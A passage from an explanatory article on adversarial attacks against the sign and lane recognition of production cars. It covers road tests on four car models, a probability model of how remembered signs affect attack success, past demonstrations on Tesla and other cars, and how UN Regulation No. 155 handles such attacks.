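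Wang's team borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024. Two recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave five combinations of car and sign. For each sign, the team made hiding attacks with three methods: the later, object-detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' sticker method, a method Zhao and colleagues published in 2019, and one Wei Jia and colleagues published in 2022. They chose these because each had already fooled detectors other than the one it was designed on. None of the three groups had released code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks and checked that they performed roughly as well as the originals or better.

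The researchers designed each attack on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six patterns per sign and 30 combinations in total. They ran the tests on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign and drove past it at 8 km/h, three times per combination. An attack succeeded if the display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, meaning before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign.

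All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack had no effect in any run. In the other two, both involving the same car, it hid the stop sign in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar detectors.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the original papers mostly counted single frames, while Wang and colleagues counted whole drives past a sign. Part of the gap therefore comes from the stricter test. The results for individual methods are more informative, and they suggest that success on academic detectors is a poor guide to success on a commercial car. Wei Jia and colleagues had reported the best transfer, 89.8%, and had fooled an unnamed production car, but their method failed on all four cars. The method of Eykholt and colleagues,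 which had the worst reported transfer, 18.9%, produced one of the two successful patterns.

The study has several limits:

- It tested only hiding attacks, and only patterns made on other detectors. An attacker who owned the same car could try out patterns on it first.
- It recorded what the display showed. None of the tests measured braking or steering.
- Three runs are few. By a common statistical standard, three successes out of three are compatible with a true rate as low as 37%, and three failures with one as high as 63%.
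- The researchers listed five models and said that they had tested four of them, but not which four or which car had failed. They had agreed this with the manufacturers, whom they informed of the results.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it includes every car sold by all five brands on the list, although they tested only one model from each of four brands. Other models from the same brand may have different cameras or software.

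### A sign seen once stays in memory

Wang and colleagues suspected that memory had protected the cars. A tracker drops an undetected object after a few seconds at most, but some of these cars kept a sign in memory until they had driven past its position. The researchers call this spatial memorisation.

To test it, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the empty spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign after a minute:

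| Car and sign | Patterns that hid the sign | Did the car remember a sign after its removal? |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

It makes sense for a car to keep a speed limit in memory, since the limit still applies after the sign is out of view. Because the car remembers signs it has detected, a hiding attack must work at every moment when the car could detect and memorise the sign, while an appearing attack only has to work once.

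Wang and colleagues turned this into two formulas:

hiding succeeds with probability f₁^(m/n) · f₂^(m/n) · … · fₙ^(m/n)

appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − g₁)^(m/n) · (1 − g₂)^(m/n) · … · (1 − gₙ)^(m/n)

They divide the stretch of road where the car can normally detect a sign into n parts. In part i, the hiding attack works in a share fᵢ of the frames and the appearing attack in a share gᵢ. The number m is how many separate chances the car has to memorise the sign:

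m = d / (v · t)

where d is the length of the stretch, v is the car's speed and t is the time it takes to memorise a sign. Suppose a car can detect a sign from 30 metres away, drives at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and needs a tenth of a second to memorise it. It then has 20 chances. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each one succeeds overall with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. An appearing attack that works only 10% of the time at each one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

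This arithmetic assumes that the 20 moments are independent. Real frames aren't, because neighbouring ones are so alike that an attack which works in one will probably work in the next. In the extreme case, all 20 frames succeed or fail together, and the car has only one real chance. The truth lies somewhere in between:

| Independent moments | Hiding attack, 90% at each moment | Appearing attack, 10% at each moment |
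|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

Memory therefore helps an appearing attack and hinders a hiding attack, but by less than the figures for 20 moments suggest.

The formula also shows that the slow test favoured the cars. At 8 km/h, the car in the example would have about 134 chances to memorise the sign instead of 20. A pattern that failed on the rooftop might work at normal speed, when the car has less time to detect the sign.

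Memory also can't explain all the failures. Car 1 didn't remember signs, yet every pattern failed on it, and both successful patterns hid a stop sign from a car that did remember them. Maps can't explain the failures either, since no map would include a temporary sign on a car park roof. The simplest explanation for many of the failures is that the cars' networks differ from the public detectors the team used to design the patterns. The team couldn't check this without access to the cars' software.

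Wang and colleagues also applied their formulas to printed stop-sign attacks that they filmed outdoors and ran through public detectors. They averaged the results over three ordinary driving speeds and a range of memorising times:

| Hiding attack | Average over single frames | Estimate for the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, white-box | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues, white-box | 87.1% | 45.1% |
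| Wei Jia and colleagues, white-box | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| Average of all three on six other detectors | 39.1% | 12.6% |

The appearing attack of Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, had a higher estimated success rate over the car's whole approach than in individual frames. It worked in only about a third as many frames as their hiding attack, but its estimated success rate over the whole approach was 87.6% in the white-box test and 64.2% on other detectors.

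The hiding estimates are probably too low for a car that brakes by itself. The hiding attack of Zhao and colleagues worked in at least 99% of frames beyond 15 metres but in only 56.6% between 5 and 10 metres, which lowers its estimate. A stop sign that the car first detects 10 metres ahead counts as a failed attack, even if the car is going too fast to stop in time. The redesigned stop-sign attack in the last section exploited this, but Wang's team did not try it on the production cars because nobody had shown that it transfers.

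### Demonstrations since 2019

In the best-known early demonstration, Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), stickers on the road made a Tesla's driver assistance steer into the oncoming lane. An adversarial picture also switched on the windscreen wipers, which respond to what a camera records. According to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*, the lane recognition coped well with broken or covered lines, but three small stickers misled it. In that test, adding a false feature was easier than hiding a real one, as with remembered signs.

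The lab had far more access than a passer-by would. Its abstract, quoted in Schneier's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, states that the work relied on full administrator rights on the car's Autopilot computer. Tesla replied that the researchers had shown the wiper picture on a television directly in front of the windscreen, and that a driver could override the steering at any time and should always be ready to do so. That answer is fair for driver assistance if the driver is paying attention, but it doesn't apply to a car with nobody at the wheel.

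A year later, McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) described a test on two Tesla models from 2016 with cameras from Mobileye, a major supplier. The researchers started with four stickers designed using their own classifier and removed them one by one, until a single small piece of tape made the car read a 35 mph limit as 85 mph. The cruise control then began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before the car reached that speed.

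The acceleration happened only with an early version of the cruise control, and only when the driver switched it on in a particular way. A 2020 car with Mobileye's newest camera was not fooled, although McAfee tested it only briefly. According to Business Insider, Mobileye objected that a person could have misread the altered sign too. If so, the sign isn't an adversarial example in the sense used here, because people wouldn't agree on the right answer. McAfee did not test this formally, but it found that many people who saw the sign did not notice the alteration, which suggests they still read it as 35.

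Attacks on production cars have improved since then. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to design pictures that resemble logos or street art but that sign recognition software classifies as road signs. They tested the pictures on cars from two leading brands, without access to either car's software. A driver passed each picture ten times while an observer watched the car's display. The cars showed a false limit of 5 km/h or a false "children crossing" sign in 97% of runs.

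This result is much stronger than the 6.67% above, which fits the theory that memory favours appearing attacks but does not prove it, because the methods, cars and signs also differed. As in the earlier study, the researchers checked only the display. In a driving simulator, their false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while three older patterns never did. The car recognised the new pattern from farther away, so it had time to react.

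Ma and colleagues also asked 121 people about the pictures. Only 21% thought the new attack showed a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. But only 41% thought they were likely to see such a picture in daily life, so many drivers might find it odd.

These experiments and the road tests of laser attacks on LiDAR show that some attacks work on real products or at driving speeds, but none shows an attack causing a crash in a current production car.

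### What people have done to cars on public roads

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone using an adversarial pattern or forged laser pulses to cause harm on a public road. News searches can miss obscure cases, and some incidents may never have reached the news.

People do interfere with driverless cars, but by simpler means than adversarial attacks. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who pulls up in front of Waymo's driverless taxis, surrounds them with traffic cones and throws eggs at them. Police attribute about 30 egging incidents since September to him, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. Seven incidents in October cost Waymo roughly $2,000. The district attorney's office brought no charges because it found no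 damage. Other people have slashed the tyres of driverless taxis or set them on fire.

The cones work because the car recognises them correctly and treats the area behind them as closed. No model makes a mistake, so this isn't an adversarial example. Better robustness wouldn't prevent this, since a car that ignored cones would be dangerous near roadworks.

Adversarial patterns also interest people who want to avoid surveillance. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* reports that in August 2026 the security researcher Bill Swearingen covered a small car in a printed pattern and drove it past a roadside camera at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The camera came from Flock, whose systems read number plates and record details such as a vehicle's make and colour. It recorded the car but apparently did not classify it as one. This was a single public test and was not aimed at self-driving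 cars, but it shows that some people have a motive to put such patterns on their own vehicles. It is not known whether a pattern made for a roadside camera would also affect the driver assistance in a following car.

### Cheaper means and ordinary errors

Sceptics can point to the Denver cones to support their main argument, that someone who wants to disrupt traffic doesn't need machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that an attacker can just remove a stop sign, which works on every car and human driver, from any angle and in any light. Ordinary fake signs are also cheaper than optimised pictures, and a car should obey a convincing fake just as a human driver would.

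For an attacker, altering a sign has an advantage over removing it because people still read the altered sign correctly. A missing stop sign endangers everyone at the junction, so somebody will probably report it. A pattern that affects only automated cars could stay up longer, and an attacker could use it to target one company's vehicles. These advantages matter for sabotage or extortion, but not much for someone who only wants to block a car.

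Sceptics also argue that ordinary errors matter more than attacks. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026. Without any attack, three of them had driven into an active construction closure six days earlier, and another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, and said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

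The suspension is only part of the cars' record. Waymo calculates that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, warned Sataua that the software has changed constantly over those miles, so the average may not describe today's cars. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

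These figures provide good evidence about ordinary traffic but little about attacks. They average over the situations the cars happened to encounter, whereas an attacker would deliberately create the rare situation in which a car fails. A car with a low crash rate can still have a serious weakness to one particular pattern.

### One model in millions of cars

The main argument for taking attacks more seriously is that cars of the same make often share software, so a pattern that fools one car may fool every car with the same camera and network, whereas human drivers make different mistakes. According to McAfee, more than 40 million vehicles had Mobileye cameras in 2020, although the cameras came in several versions and the tape did not fool the newest one.

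The study of four production cars supports part of this argument. Its patterns did not carry over from one brand to another, so a single poster that fools all cars seems unlikely. But the low average success rate understates what an attacker could achieve by testing patterns in advance. They could buy or rent Car 2, try six patterns on its stop-sign recognition and keep one of the two that worked in every run. The same approach would have failed for the other four combinations of car and sign, so on this evidence the risk is concentrated in particular products.

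Shared software also helps defenders, since a manufacturer that learns of a weakness may be able to correct it in the whole fleet at once, provided the problem can be fixed in software. According to Business Insider, Tesla said it would not fix hardware problems on the generation of cars that McAfee had tested. Steve Povolny, one of the McAfee researchers, found this worrying because many of those cars were still on the road.

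Attack methods also keep improving, so an attack that failed in a test a few years ago is only weak reassurance. In digital tests on eight detectors, Ma and colleagues' attack had an average success rate of 82.7%, compared with 15.3% for an earlier method that also used a diffusion model. The redesigned stop-sign attack in the last section is another example.

The lack of confirmed incidents is some evidence that attacks are rare, because a series of crashes at one altered sign would probably attract attention. But a car that brakes for a false sign may look like one that brakes for no reason, and an investigator might not think to examine a poster beside the road. Tesla said in 2019 that it had never seen a customer affected by anything in the Keen report, but it could have missed incidents that it didn't recognise as attacks.

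Povolny told Fortune (2020) that he thought it "quite improbable" that attackers would use such tricks before cars became truly autonomous, and he hoped manufacturers would have fixed the flaws by then. Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week without a driver, which weakens his reason for thinking attacks improbable.

### What vehicle rules require

UNECE, a United Nations commission, maintains the most important international rule on car security, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). The rule has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. The United States, where Waymo operates and Wang's team tested its cars, does not apply it.

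Before a manufacturer can sell a new type of vehicle under the regulation, it has to:

1. Obtain a certificate for its security management system, which is valid for at most three years.
2. Carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment of the vehicle type.
3. Protect the vehicle against the risks it has identified, with measures in proportion to them.
4. Test whether those measures work.

The approval authority checks the documents and arranges for a sample of the measures to be tested on a vehicle. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not met these requirements.

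The risk assessment has to cover every threat on a list in the regulation, "as well as any other relevant risk". The list is mainly about hacking in the usual sense, such as break-ins to company servers, forged radio messages and malicious software updates. It doesn't mention altered road signs or adversarial pictures, and its closest entries fit the attacks in earlier sections poorly:

| Attack | Closest threat on the list | Protection listed for it |
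|---|---|---|
| Stickers on signs, false signs, road patches, camouflage | None | None |
| Forged laser pulses or radio interference | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls for systems with remote access |
| Tampering with the sensor itself | Manipulation of the information a sensor collects, for example with a magnet near the gearbox | Measures against unauthorised access |

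Access controls can't stop a laser beam from the roadside. The regulation makes a more useful suggestion for a different threat, the falsification of driving data such as mileage. It notes that comparing data from different sources could reduce the effect of manipulated sensors. Consistency checks between cameras and LiDAR use the same idea and have the weaknesses already described.

A manufacturer therefore has to consider adversarial signs only if it or the authority regards them as a relevant risk. UNECE defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", so a manufacturer could argue that a sticker on a sign doesn't count because it threatens no component of the car. In *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis from Delft supported by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, Gao argues more generally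 that current rules concentrate on the vehicle and its parts and do not address attacks from its surroundings. The clause on other relevant risks partly answers that criticism, but an approval authority can test much less against a general clause than against a named threat.

Technical standards divide the problem in a similar way. The regulation names three of them as examples of what the authority's assessors should know. ISO 26262 covers hazards from electronic faults. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation, such as a camera that misreads a dirty sign. ISO/SAE 21434 covers security, including how engineers should analyse threats. A deliberately altered sign involves both the camera's limits and an attacker, so ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 are both relevant. Neither requires a car to achieve a minimum success rate against adversarial patterns.

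After approval, manufacturers have to monitor their vehicles for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year, including on any new kinds of attack. These reports could eventually show more clearly how often attacks happen, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to publish them.
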